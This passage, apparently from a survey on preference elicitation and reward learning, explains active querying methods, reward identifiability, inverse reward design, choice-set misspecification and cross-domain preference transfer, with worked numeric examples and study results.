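In another simulation, the agent could ask about every option it could recommend, and most of the options were near-duplicates. The most informative option to ask about was one of the worst to recommend. A rival algorithm had to ask about every option at least once, so it needed more questions as the number of near-duplicates grew. RAGE avoided this increase.

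### Choices instead of scores

People usually find it easier to say which of two things they prefer than to score each one. *Improved Confidence Bounds for the Linear Logistic Model and Applications to Bandits* (Jun, Jain and colleagues, 2020) adapts RAGE to such choices. It treats comparing $x$ with $y$ as asking about a single option with features $x-y$. The agent can ask about this difference but cannot recommend it, so the problem is transductive even if the agent compares only executable options.

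If the user chooses $x$ with probability $p$ under the logistic model, the question has weight $p(1-p)$ in the matrix $M(\lambda)$. The weight is 0.25 when she is equally likely to choose either option and 0.007 when she chooses the same option 99.3% of the time.

Two of their examples show how much this can matter. Suppose a user would enjoy either of two films, each with a utility close to 5, and says yes to "Would you enjoy this film?" with probability 99.3%. If the agent can ask only this question about each film, its estimate of the difference in utility has a variance of about 600 divided by the number of questions. If it can ask "Which would you enjoy more?", the variance is 4 divided by the number of questions, so it needs about 150 times fewer questions for the same precision. This advantage grows exponentially with the utility of the two films.

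The agent can't tell at first which questions have lopsided answers, since that depends on the weights it is trying to learn. The adapted algorithm, RAGE-GLM, therefore starts with a burn-in phase to estimate the weights roughly, and this phase can be very long if some questions have nearly certain answers. Jun and colleagues prove that for some problems every method needs a number of questions that grows exponentially with the number of features, even when the best option is well ahead of the rest, whereas this exponential growth doesn't occur with scores.

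Jun and colleagues tested the algorithm on pictures of shoes. People had compared pairs of shoes by how open, pointy, sporty or comfortable they looked. The researchers fitted weights on 25 features to these answers, treated the weights as the truth and simulated new answers from them. The agent could ask about 5,000 random pairs and had to find the best of about 3,000 shoes.

| Quality | RAGE-GLM | Fixed plan |
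|---|---|---|
| Open | 91.7 million | 269 million |
| Comfortable | 4.55 million | 8.54 million |
| Sporty | 229,000 | 229,000 |
| Pointy | 238,000 | 238,000 |

For the last two qualities, the burn-in phase alone was enough. Even the smallest of these question counts is more than a single user could answer. The largest comes from requiring the very best shoe when the runner-up is only about 0.0001 behind, a gap few buyers would notice. These methods are therefore more useful for choosing which questions to ask than for deciding when to stop.

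### When utility is not a weighted sum

Poor coverage magnifies errors in the model as well as noise, and asking more questions reduces only the noise. In the two-feature example, suppose the user's utility for each askable option differs from the weighted sum by up to 0.03. If the agent asks about feature 2 directly, its estimate of $w_2$ is off by at most 0.03 however many questions it asks. If it can ask only about (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), the two deviations can add up to 0.06, which becomes an error of 0.6 in $w_2$ after multiplying by ten. That error is larger than the gap of 0.5, so the agent can become certain that the worse option is better.

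The agent could use a richer model, such as one that includes products of features, but it would then have more weights to learn and its questions would have to cover all of them. Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, studies learners that don't know how complex a model they need. He shows that such a learner can adapt to the true complexity with only a modest penalty when the goal is to find the best option. He also considers misspecified models, where none of the available models is exactly right. But if the utility function departs from the weighted sum only among options that the agent can't ask about, the agent can't detect the departure from the answers.

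### A few questions about a fixed pool

Real users answer perhaps ten questions, which is enough in some settings. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) describes UserAlign, a method for fitting a generative model's reply to one person without retraining the model. For a prompt such as "What should I cook for dinner tonight?", the model writes 20 varied replies. UserAlign shows the user two at a time, asks which she prefers, and then gives her the one it predicts she will like best.

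UserAlign models the user's preferences with the logistic model, on features that a standard language or image model computes for each reply. The first reply in each pair has the highest estimated utility. The second is the one that could beat it by the most under any weights that are still plausible. UserAlign stops when no reply could beat the first by more than a set amount.

Pădurean and colleagues prove that one version of this method finds a nearly best reply with high probability, but it learns slowly because it allows for mistaken answers. The practical version treats every answer as correct and, if no weights fit all the answers, uses the single best estimate. The researchers argue that people have clear and stable preferences during a short session, which seems reasonable for dinner ideas.

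A study tested the practical version on 960 people. Half chose from pools of 40 dinner ideas and half from pools of 40 images. Some took on an assigned persona, and others followed their own tastes. The score was how often people preferred the reply the method chose to the model's default one. The comparison method asked about random pairs.

| Method and whose tastes | Food, 5 questions | Food, 10 questions | Images, 10 questions | Images, 20 questions |
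|---|---|---|---|---|
| UserAlign, own tastes | 79.2% | 85.8% | 79.8% | 82.4% |
| Random pairs, own tastes | 73.3% | 76.7% | 78.3% | 79.2% |
| UserAlign, persona | 82.5% | 89.2% | 81.7% | 90.0% |
| Random pairs, persona | 71.7% | 78.3% | 75.6% | 81.5% |

A reply picked at random from the pool, without any questions, won between 42% and 47% of the time. Most of the benefit therefore came from asking questions, even about random pairs. Choosing the pairs well added more, but each percentage has a standard error of about 3 or 4 points, so the advantage over random pairs could easily be chance for people who chose images by their own tastes. The gains were clearest for people playing a persona, whose preferences were probably simpler.

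The agent asked about the same pool of replies from which it made its final choice, so these results don't show that ten questions are enough when askable and executable options differ. The task was also easier than the shoe problem because the pool was small and a reply only had to beat the default, not every other reply. If answers are error-free, an agent with no model of the user can find the best of 20 replies in 19 comparisons by keeping the winner each time. Pădurean and colleagues suggest reducing the number of questions by using a person's answers from earlier prompts. That would make the problem transductive, because replies to an old prompt can't answer a new one.

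### Planning the questions and the recommendation together

The number of questions can also be fixed in advance, for example by the length of a questionnaire. In *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020) ask how good a recommendation an agent can guarantee after $K$ comparisons. They allow the options the agent can ask about to differ from those it can carry out.

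In the offline version, the agent chooses all $K$ questions before it hears any answers. This suits a paper questionnaire, or a study in which everyone must answer the same questions. The agent solves

$$\max_{q_1,\dots,q_K}\;\min_{r_1,\dots,r_K}\;\max_{x\in\mathcal{E}}\;\min_{w\in W(q,r)}\;u(x;w)$$

where $W(q,r)$ is the set of weights that fit the answers. Reading from left to right, the agent picks the questions, the least helpful answers come back, the agent picks a recommendation, and the user turns out to have the weights for which it is worst. A second form of the problem replaces utility with worst-case regret.

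Vayanos and colleagues let the user choose the worse of two options by mistake, but they limit the total utility she can misjudge across all her answers. She may confuse two options of similar utility, but she can't choose one that is much worse than the other.

Vayanos and colleagues prove that if an agent aims for the highest guaranteed utility and can mix its options freely, questions never improve the guarantee. Take the two flats without gardens, and suppose that the user's weights on quiet and nearness lie between 4 and 10 and add up to 14. Without a question, the agent can guarantee her only 4. If it asks "A or B?" and recommends the flat she names, it can guarantee 7 but no more, because she may value the two almost equally. If she could live in each flat for half the year, the agent could guarantee 7 without asking anything, and no question could raise that figure.

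The proof doesn't extend to regret. Splitting the year could leave her 3 worse off than in her favourite flat, whereas asking "A or B?" reduces that loss to 0. Minimizing regret is therefore the better goal for an agent that can mix options.

The offline problem is hard to solve because $K$ comparisons can produce $2^K$ patterns of answers, each with its own recommendation. Vayanos and colleagues start with a few patterns and add others only when they would change the solution. They also ignore the order of the questions, and together these two techniques made the search 135 times faster on average. Planning ten questions still took more than two hours, which is acceptable for a questionnaire but not for a conversation.

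On randomly generated problems, one well-chosen question achieved 62% of the improvement in guaranteed utility that complete knowledge of the user would bring, and ten well-chosen questions achieved 78%. Ten random questions achieved 56%.

In the online version, the agent hears each answer before it chooses the next question, and it picks each question as if it were the last. In simulations with 50 users per problem, this gave much better guarantees than five other methods, but the recommendations differed less. After five questions, the recommended option's average rank among the user's favourites was 5.7, compared with 7.5 for the best rival method that estimates the user's weights by Bayesian updating. After ten questions, the rival method was slightly ahead, at 4.0 against 4.3. Planning for the worst case seems to help most when the agent can ask very few questions.

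Vayanos and colleagues apply the method to housing for homeless people in Los Angeles. At the time, more than 66,000 people there were homeless on any given night, and about 23,000 housing units had become available over the previous year. Officials have to decide who gets the units, and they can't try out several policies on real people to see which they like. They can compare two policies by their likely results but find it very hard to state all their priorities.

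The study generated 25 candidate policies. Each was a small decision tree that used facts about a person to set their chances of getting permanent housing with support, short-term help with rent, or services only. The study described each policy by 17 features: the share of people still housed after a year, two measures of how simple the policy was, and 14 measures of fairness, such as results by race, gender and age. Nobody had used these policies, so Vayanos and colleagues estimated their results from the records of 22,165 people in 16 US communities.

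One well-chosen offline question guaranteed lower regret than ten random questions typically did. In the online version, seven questions were always enough to find the best of the 25 policies if the answers were consistent. Separating 25 policies would take at least five two-answer questions, even if the questions were perfect. When answers contained errors, the policy the agent recommended after seven questions was always among the best six. Performance fell only slightly when the agent misjudged the size of the errors.

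These answers came from 50 simulated officials whose values were weighted sums of the 17 features. The questions and the recommendations seem to have come from the same 25 policies, so the application doesn't test what happens when the two sets differ. A real official would also be comparing estimates, which assume that the records contain everything that influenced who got which kind of help. If the estimates are wrong, she could answer every question correctly and still end up with a policy whose results she would reject.

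## When does a utility function learned from one set of options hold for another?

An agent that has learned how a user chooses between Chicago homes can use her answers to pick a Boston home for her only if three things are true. First, her answers must determine her utility function precisely enough to show which Boston home she would prefer. Second, the features that matter in Boston must also have been present in Chicago. If some Boston homes flood and none of the Chicago ones did, the agent can't tell from her answers how much she minds flooding. Third, the agent must know which homes she was choosing among, because a choice shows only that she preferred one home to the others on offer.

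If utility is a weighted sum and each option is a single item, the first two conditions together mean that the options the agent can ask about must span the differences between the options it can carry out. Tasks with several steps leave more room for error.

### Different reward functions can fit the same answers

Suppose a delivery robot starts in a building's depot and finishes when it reaches the office. It can go through a door into the lobby and then on to the office, or climb the stairs straight there. A delivery is worth 10 to the robot's owner, but climbing the stairs causes wear that reduces this by 4. Each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 10%, so the lobby route, which takes one extra step, is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the stairs are worth 10 − 4 = 6.

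*Potential shaping* changes the reward function without changing which behaviour is best. It gives every state a number $\Phi$, its potential, with 0 for the state that ends the task, and replaces the reward $R$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and arriving in $s'$ with

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount, here 0.9. If the lobby has a potential of 20 and the other two states have 0, the rewards become:

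| Move | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Depot to lobby | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 20 − 0 = 18 |
| Lobby to office | 10 | 10 + 0 − 20 = −10 |
| Depot to office by the stairs | 6 | 6 |

The shaped rewards differ greatly from the true ones, but the lobby route is still worth 18 + 0.9 × (−10) = 9 and the stairs are still worth 6, because the robot gains the lobby's potential when it arrives and loses it when it leaves. If the owner only compares complete deliveries, she will give the same answers under both reward functions, so the agent can't tell them apart however many questions it asks.

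This does no harm until the robot moves to a building where the door is locked. Suppose the agent has learned a reward for each action in each state. The shaped reward for pushing the door is 18, and the robot can push it repeatedly for a total of 18/(1 − 0.9) = 180, so it never takes the stairs. If the agent had instead learned a reward for each *transition*, the robot would get the 18 only if it reached the lobby. But in the old building, pushing the door could never leave the robot in the depot, so nothing the owner said there determines the reward for that transition.

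The agent could ask about part of a delivery, such as whether she would rather the robot went to the lobby and stopped there or took the stairs to the office. The robot would never stop at the lobby on a real job. If she counts only the rewards collected so far, she will choose the stairs under her true reward function (6 against 0) and the lobby under the shaped one (18 against 6), so the agent can tell the two functions apart from her answer. If she thinks about where each move leads, she will choose the lobby under both, and the agent will learn nothing.

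### What each kind of feedback leaves open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which reward functions an agent could never tell apart, even with unlimited data, for each common kind of feedback. Some of their results are:

| What the agent learns from | What it cannot determine |
|---|---|
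| Noisy choices between parts of trajectories | Rewards for impossible transitions |
| Noisy choices between complete trajectories | Shaping, and rewards for transitions the robot cannot reach |
| Error-free choices between complete trajectories | The same, plus the scale of the rewards and perhaps more |
| Demonstrations by an expert who acts slightly at random | Shaping, rewards for transitions the robot cannot reach, and how a reward is divided among an action's possible results |
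| Demonstrations by a perfect expert | Anything that leaves the expert's best actions best |

Noisy choices can reveal more than error-free ones. Under the logistic model with $\beta=1$, if the owner chooses the lobby route over the stairs 95% of the time, the agent can infer that their values differ by about 3. From an owner who never made mistakes, it would learn only that the lobby route was better. The agent needs to know more than that if the lobby route starts to fail half the time. If the route is worth 9 when it works and 0 when it fails, it averages 4.5, less than the stairs' value of about 6, so the agent should take the stairs. If the route were worth 20 when it worked and the stairs were still worth 6, the agent should try the lobby, but an error-free owner would have given the same answers in both cases. Skalse and colleagues warn that this advantage of noisy choices depends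 heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data, so an agent with ten answers shouldn't rely on it.

Ambiguity matters only if the reward functions that fit the user's answers lead to different decisions. This is why Ellis and colleagues aim their questions at differences that affect the target setting. For a robot that stays in the same environment and needs only a good policy, Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of feedback are good enough. The main exception is error-free comparisons, because an order of preference doesn't show which risks are worth taking.

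The situation is much worse when the environment changes. Suppose an action succeeds half the time, and the true reward is 10 for success and 0 for failure. The average reward is 5. Rewards of −1,000 for success and 1,010 for failure have the same average, so an expert would behave identically under either reward function. In a new environment where the action always succeeds, it is worth 10 under the first reward function and −1,000 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent learned only from behaviour of this kind, the learned reward can take any value for every action whose results have changed.

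That result holds only if rewards depend on where an action leads. It also doesn't apply to an agent that can ask the owner to compare a success with a failure. Her answer would immediately reveal the −1,000. Asking the owner therefore has an advantage over watching her, provided that the question shows her the results of actions and not just the actions.

### Learning from more than one environment

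The locked door caused trouble because the agent had information from only one building. If the owner demonstrated a delivery in the second building, they would take the stairs, and the agent could rule out a reward of 18 for pushing the door. For this reason, Skalse and colleagues suggest collecting data in several environments. They cite Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) and Cao and colleagues (2021), who found that behaviour across several tasks leaves less ambiguity than behaviour in one.

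Earlier work gave a yes-or-no test for whether two environments differ enough. If they pass and an expert in each has the same reward function, the experts' behaviour determines the reward for each action in each state up to a constant, which doesn't affect any decision. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that this guarantee fails when the agent knows the experts' behaviour only approximately, from a finite number of demonstrations.

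Their counterexample has two states, and the experts want to be in the second. In the first environment, an expert's actions don't affect which state comes next. In the second environment, one action has a very small effect. The two environments pass the test, but the experts have so little control that their behaviour is also almost perfect for someone who wants to *avoid* the second state. An agent can easily learn this reversed reward function from a finite number of demonstrations. If it then moves to an environment where its actions determine the next state, it will leave the state the experts wanted to reach.

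Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the test with an angle $\theta$ that measures how differently actions work in the two environments. If both experts come within $\hat\varepsilon$ of the best possible behaviour under the learned reward, then a policy based on that reward will come within

$$\varepsilon=\frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta/2)}$$

of the best in *any* environment with the same states and actions. The constants $\eta$ and $\sigma$ depend on the problem. When the angle is small, halving it makes the possible loss about four times as large. With demonstrations from only one environment, they can still guarantee a small loss in environments that are similar enough.

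The same pattern appeared in a simulated grid with wind. The agent learned from two experts, one with a north wind and one with an east wind, and then had to act either with a south wind or with no wind and rearranged controls. The learned reward transferred better when the wind was stronger, which made the two experts' environments more different. But each expert supplied between 1,000 and a million demonstrations, and the guarantee is very loose. One factor in the bound is about 485 million under the usual model of an expert whose choices are partly random, with a moderate amount of randomness, a discount of 0.9 and rewards no larger than 1.

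An agent that asks questions should probably vary the circumstances it asks about. With the quarantine official described by Laidlaw and Russell, for example, it should also ask about travellers with no test result.

### When the old setting lacked something that matters

The second condition fails most obviously when a designer writes a reward function and the robot later meets something she hadn't thought of. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her test environments contain only dirt, grass and targets, so she writes nothing about lava. A robot that takes her reward function literally will treat lava as harmless and may drive through it.

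Inverse reward design treats the reward function she wrote as evidence about what she wants, and only in the environment she wrote it for. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights she wrote, $w$ the weights she really has, and $\tilde M$ the training environment. The method assumes that she is more likely to write weights that make the robot do what she wants there:

$$P(\tilde w\mid w,\tilde M)\propto e^{\beta\,w^\top\tilde\phi}$$

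Here $\tilde\phi$ lists how much of each feature the robot would encounter in $\tilde M$, on average, if it followed $\tilde w$. The training environment has no lava, so the entry for lava is 0 whatever Alice writes. Her true weight on lava is multiplied by 0, so she is equally likely to write the same reward function whether she hates lava or loves it. Seeing that function therefore doesn't change the robot's beliefs about lava.

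The same reasoning applies to features that always occurred together. In another test, two sensors gave the same readings for every kind of terrain during training. Afterwards, one sensor read lava as a target and the other read it as grass. Alice's weights relied on the first sensor, but weights that relied on the second would have produced the same behaviour in training. The agent therefore did not rely on either sensor alone, and went to a target for which their readings matched.

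Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured how often simulated robots touched lava when it covered 5% of a new map. Robots that used inverse reward design and planned for the worst case did so far less often than robots that took the written reward literally, even when the robots had no lava detector and saw each square only as 50 numbers. Both kinds did worse when the written reward relied on a classifier that sorted each square into dirt, grass or target. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target, so the literal robots treated it as one. The robots using inverse reward design had a harder inference to make, because they had to find weights on the 50 raw numbers that explained behaviour based on the classifier's labels.

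The method takes a lot of computation because the agent has to work out what the robot would have done under every reward function Alice might have written. A faster approximation discards the written weights and keeps only the behaviour they produce in training, as if Alice had demonstrated it herself. Both versions assume that the agent describes the world in terms that can capture what she cares about. If it recorded only the colour of each square, there might be no set of weights that matched her preferences.

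### Asking the designer to compare reward functions

A finished reward function shows only what the designer thinks is best in the training environment. In an example from *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018), Alice is testing a program that books flights. She adjusts its reward function until it picks the best flight on offer, a $7 daytime flight with no stops. She never thinks to penalise overnight flights, because the program hasn't wrongly picked one during testing, and it later books her one. The paper's method gets more information by having the designer choose between reward functions that the agent proposes.

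The agent would ask the user to choose between two reward functions, one that leads to a $6 overnight flight and one that leads to an $8 daytime flight. She would prefer the $7 flight to either, but by choosing the $8 flight she reveals that she dislikes flying overnight. Comparing inferior options can add a lot of information. Naming the best of ten reward functions has ten possible outcomes, while enough pairwise comparisons can rank all ten in any of 3.6 million orders.

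Alice can judge each reward function by the behaviour it produces, so she doesn't have to judge its numbers. The agent can also ask her to set the weights on one or two features while it holds the others fixed, perhaps using sliders that show how the behaviour changes.

Mindermann and colleagues tested this only with simulated designers, on two tasks, choosing flights and navigating a grid, each with 20 features. As few as five small questions, even when chosen at random, led to better decisions in new environments than a single choice from the whole set of reward functions. Choosing the questions by information gain improved the results further. However, the simulated designers made mistakes in exactly the way the agent assumed.

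The method also does not solve the lava problem. Every comparison is about behaviour in the training environment, so if lava never appears there, no number of answers from Alice will reveal how much weight she gives it. The agent would have to change the training environment or describe a different environment and ask her about that.

### What could she have chosen instead?

The third condition is easy to overlook because an agent that asks "which of these two?" knows what the choices were. But agents often learn from other things people do, and these are also choices. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe them all in the same way. The agent needs a *choice set*, which contains everything the person could have said or done, and a *grounding function*, which maps each item in the set to robot behaviour. It assumes that the person was more likely to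 choose an item if the corresponding behaviour had a higher reward, as in the logistic model.

| What she does | What she could have done instead | What the agent compares |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrates a task | Demonstrated it any other way | The possible demonstrations |
| Switches the robot off | Left it running | Staying where it is, and what it was about to do |
| Says "avoid the rug" | Given another instruction | The routes that fit each instruction |
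| Writes a reward function | Written a different one | The training behaviour that each would produce |
| Scolds the robot | Praised it | What she expected, and what it did |

The options a person chose from can change what her choice means. For example, a robot could obey the instruction "Do not go into the water" by standing still, but a person who wanted that would probably have said so. The robot can work this out only if it considers what else she could have said. Jeon and colleagues also interpret feedback this way, and they let the agent choose which kind of feedback to ask for. In their tests, demonstrations gave the most information at first, and comparisons became more useful once the agent knew roughly what the person wanted.

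They also note that the agent usually can't see the choice set, so it may be wrong about it. Suppose the user choosing between flats A and B picks A, which is quiet but has no garden. The agent's records still include P, a quiet flat with a garden, which other tenants have already taken, and the agent mistakenly believes that she chose between A and P.

If she wants a garden, P is worth 8 more to her than A, so under the logistic model with $\beta=1$ she would pick A with probability 0.0003. If she doesn't care about gardens, she would pick A half the time. The agent started with a 50% probability that she wants a garden, and after she picks A, Bayes' rule cuts it to 0.07%. But she told the agent nothing about gardens, because none of the flats on her list had one. If another quiet flat with a garden comes up at a slightly higher rent, the agent won't recommend it, although the garden may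 be worth 8 to her.

### How much a wrong choice set costs

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives a similar example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts because she didn't notice the cheaper ones. It sorts mistakes about the choice set into five classes, according to how the agent's assumed set differs from the real one and whether the best option in either set was open to the person. To measure the effect of these mistakes, a person was simulated demonstrating a route across a grid with lava and a goal that gave a reward of 2. The effect was measured as regret, which is the reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the true choice set, so it is negative when the mistake happened to help.

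| Class | The agent's assumed choice set | Could the person choose the best option? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Leaves options out | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | Adds options | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Leaves some out and adds others | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | Adds options | No | 0.228 |
| B3 | Leaves some out and adds others | No | 2.059 |

If the person could choose the best option, the mistakes made little difference on average. The results for A1 and A2 mirror each other because swapping the real and assumed sets turns one into the other. Freedman and colleagues prove that if such swaps are equally likely and the person would make the same choice from either set, the expected regret is exactly 0.

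Regret was much higher in class B3, reaching 24.7 in the worst case. Here the agent can believe that the person picked her *worst* option, and so learn the opposite of what she wants. One simulated person had only poor routes to choose from and took the one with slightly less lava. Every other route in the agent's assumed set was shorter and had less lava, so the agent concluded that she liked long journeys and lava. The flat example also belongs in this class, since the agent left out B and added P.

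These averages come from only 24 cases per class, and the median regret was 0 in all five. Freedman and colleagues also drew most of the choice sets at random, but real people's oversights aren't random. In a separate test, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the agent assumed she had also rejected a route that avoided the lava but didn't reach the goal. Wrongly including that one route led to a regret of 0.67.

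Freedman and colleagues tentatively advise agents to assume a large choice set, which makes class B3 less likely. In the flat example, this would help only partly. If the agent assumed that she had chosen from A, B and P, it would correctly become almost certain that she values quiet, but it would put the probability that she wants a garden at only 0.08%. The agent would do better to find out what was on her list.

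### What to do when the answers don't carry over

An agent that can't rely on the answers it has can ask again about whatever they left open, or it can choose something acceptable under every utility function that still fits them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robots did the second. They sampled sets of weights from the agent's beliefs and chose the trajectory $\xi$ that did best under the least favourable of them:

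$$\max_{\xi}\;\min_{w}\;w^\top\phi(\xi)$$

where $\phi(\xi)$ lists the features of the trajectory. Some of the sampled weights made lava terrible, so the robots went round it.

This kind of caution needs a reference point, because utility has no natural zero. Suppose flat A is worth 10, and a new flat, G, is identical except for a garden. G is worth 18 if the user loves gardens, or 2 if the user has hay fever. The cautious choice is A. But if the agent measures every flat's worth relative to G, then G is always worth 0 and A is worth either −8 or 8, so the cautious choice becomes G, even though neither the flats nor the user has changed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points and got the best results by comparing each trajectory with typical behaviour in the training environment, though they expect the right choice to vary. Worst-case regret doesn't depend on a reference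 point, but it doesn't favour either flat here, because choosing either one could leave the user 8 worse off than choosing the other.

Caution also rules out good options. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava. They expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be the key to doing better. In the example with A and G, if the two possibilities are equally likely, asking about gardens raises the expected utility from 10 to 14. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) combines questions to the designer with cautious planning under the remaining uncertainty.

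Neither approach helps an overconfident agent. After misreading the user's choice of flat, the agent is more than 99.9% sure that she doesn't want a garden. It calculates that asking her about gardens would be worth about 0.005, so it would probably not ask. Freedman and colleagues suggest that the agent check its assumed choice set with the person. Here, it would only need to ask whether any of the flats she looked at had a garden.

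## How are preferences mapped from one domain to another?

The user who moved from Chicago to Boston was choosing homes in both cities, so the same features described her options before and after the move. Suppose she now asks the agent to book a hotel for a three-day conference. The agent knows how she chooses flats but has never asked her about hotels. It could look for features that flats and hotels share, study people who have chosen both, or describe her preferences in sentences general enough to apply to both kinds of choice.

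### Reusing weights on shared features

The simplest method is to pick attributes that describe both domains, such as quiet, price and travel time, and score every flat and hotel on them. The agent then learns the user's weights from her choices between flats and uses the same weights to rank hotels.

The weights have to be in the right units. Suppose a user would pay £100 a month more in rent to live ten minutes closer to work. She makes about 40 journeys to and from work each month, so she would be paying £100 to save 400 minutes, or 25p a minute. If she makes six journeys between her hotel and a conference, a hotel ten minutes closer would save her 60 minutes, which is worth £15 at the same rate. An agent that recorded her preference as "ten minutes is worth £100" would book the closer hotel even if it cost £100 more.

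Prices are also hard to carry over between domains, because £40 is cheap for headphones and expensive for a cable. *Multi-TAP* (Kang and Lee, 2026) describes a recommender that carries information about Amazon shoppers from one department to another. It records whether a shopper usually buys from the cheapest, middle or most expensive third of each product category. In two tests, it made slightly better recommendations with relative levels like these than with raw prices and ratings.

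Even with correct units, the agent can misjudge the user's preferences if her circumstances have changed. If her employer is paying for the hotel, the agent learns little from how much of her own money she would spend to save a minute.

### When the catalogue lacks the user's own concept

A parent may think of a safe car as one with air bags and child restraints, while someone who drives fast cars may think of brakes and roll bars. The catalogue can list all these parts, but it can't have a single column for "safe", because buyers mean different things by it. Boutilier, Regan and Viappiani (2010), in *Simultaneous Elicitation of Preference Features and Utility*, let the buyer use her own concept and have the agent learn what she means. Her utility for car $x$ is

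$$u(x;w,c)=r(x;w)+w_b\,c(x)$$

where $r$ is the usual weighted sum of catalogue features, $c(x)$ is 1 if the car fits her concept and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_b$ is the bonus she gives to a car that fits.

The agent can ask the user to compare two cars, or it can ask "Do you consider this car safe?". It needs both kinds of question because a user who prefers one car to another may like its catalogue features better, or may consider only that car safe. The agent calculates how much of its worst-case regret comes from not knowing her weights and how much comes from not knowing her concept of a safe car, then asks about whichever contributes more.

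So the agent can often stop before it has the full definition. If it learns that a safe car must have side air bags, and no car in the user's price range has them, the rest of the definition can't affect its recommendation.

Boutilier and colleagues tested the method on simulated buyers of products with 20 yes-or-no features. The buyers' concepts combined about three conditions on average. The method halved worst-case regret in about 12 questions. The actual loss from its recommendation fell faster, to about 2% of its starting value after ten questions, and the agent found the best product after about 30. Real buyers may not apply their definitions as consistently as the simulated buyers did.

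The study covered only one domain, but the formula suggests what an agent might reuse in another. A parent who gives a large bonus to safe cars may also give one to safe flats, so the agent could reuse $w_b$ as a first guess. It couldn't reuse the definition of "safe", because a flat has no air bags, so it would have to ask which flats she considers safe.

### Value transfer in environmental economics

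For decades, economists have used the features two places share to estimate the value of one from the value of the other. For example, a government may want to know how much people would pay for a cleaner river but have no money for a new survey. It can use the answers people gave about another river instead. This method is called *value transfer* or *benefit transfer*.

Suppose households near river A said they would pay an average of £20 a year for cleaner water, and incomes near river B are 20% lower. If willingness to pay falls in proportion to income, the estimate for B is £16 a year per household, or £160,000 a year for 10,000 households. A more careful analyst fits a function that predicts willingness to pay from variables such as income, distance to the river and water quality, then puts in the figures for B. This method, called *function transfer*, is very close to reusing weights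 on shared features.

Researchers measure the error by carrying out the second survey anyway. If households near B say they would pay £25, the transferred figure of £16 is 36% too low. Kaul, Boyle and colleagues (2013), in *What Can We Learn from Benefit Transfer Errors?*, collected 1,071 such errors from 31 studies. The median error was 39%, but some very large errors raised the mean to 172%. Function transfers were generally more accurate than transfers of a single value.

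These figures compare one survey with another, so they don't reveal hypothetical bias that affects both. They also describe averages over many households, where individual differences partly cancel out, so errors will probably be larger when an agent transfers one person's values.

A 39% error doesn't always matter. Suppose the agent estimates from the user's choice of flat that a quiet hotel is worth £20 a night more to her than a noisy one. If that estimate could be up to 39% too high or too low, the true figure would be between about £14 and £33. The agent can then book the quiet hotel without asking if it costs £5 more, but should ask if it costs £18 more.

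### Learning a map from people seen in both domains

Sometimes the agent has no shared features to work with. Many recommenders describe each user with a list of numbers that they learn from ratings, and these numbers have no fixed meaning. The third number for films may have nothing to do with the third number for books. Man, Shen and colleagues (2017), in *Cross-Domain Recommendation*, get round this by learning how the two lists correspond:

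1. In each domain separately, the system gives every user and every item a list of numbers, chosen so that a user's numbers and an item's numbers together predict her rating.
2. It takes the people who have rated both films and books and fits a function that turns each person's film numbers into her book numbers as accurately as possible.
3. For a user who has rated only films, it applies the function to her film numbers and recommends the books that best match the result.

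In a small example, each user has one number per domain. Three people have film numbers of −1, 1 and 2, and book numbers of −2, 2 and 4. The function that fits them doubles the film number, so the system gives a new user with a film number of 1.5 a book number of 3. The mapping doesn't require labels for what the numbers measure, such as a liking for dark stories in films or for crime novels in books.

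One function for everyone can fail badly when people with the same taste in films differ in their taste in books. Suppose half of those with a film number of 1 have a book number of 2, and the other half have −2. The function with the smallest squared error predicts 0, which is wrong for all of them. *Personalized Transfer of User Preferences for Cross-domain Recommendation* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) generates a separate function for each user from the items she liked in the first domain. If the crime readers mostly watch adaptations of novels, the system can learn to give them a different function from other fans of dark films.

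A personalised function still depends on people who are active in both domains. These people may be unusually keen readers, so the link between their tastes in the two domains may not hold for someone who rarely reads.

Kang and Lee try to transfer only the information that suits the new domain. A language model writes short descriptions of how each shopper behaves in each department, covering price, ratings, popularity, and how widely and how often she shops. The system starts from her description in the new department and adds whatever fits from the old one. They trained this system and the systems they compared it with on older Amazon data and tested them on later data. The table shows how often at least one of the top five recommendations was an item the shopper went on to review.

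| From → to | New department only (LightGCN) | Best earlier transfer method (PPA) | Multi-TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronics → home | 1.77% | 3.06% | 3.23% |
| Home → electronics | 2.21% | 1.79% | 2.44% |
| Sports → clothing | 1.66% | 3.36% | 4.09% |
| Clothing → sports | 2.20% | 2.25% | 2.08% |
| Home → toys | 0.96% | 1.35% | 1.56% |
| Toys → home | 1.75% | 2.98% | 3.11% |

The percentages are low partly because each system had to choose from tens of thousands of items. Transfer methods usually did better than LightGCN, which uses no data from the other department. But all five of the earlier transfer methods did worse than LightGCN when they used purchases for the home to recommend electronics. So data from one domain can make recommendations in another worse, even when transfer in the opposite direction helps.

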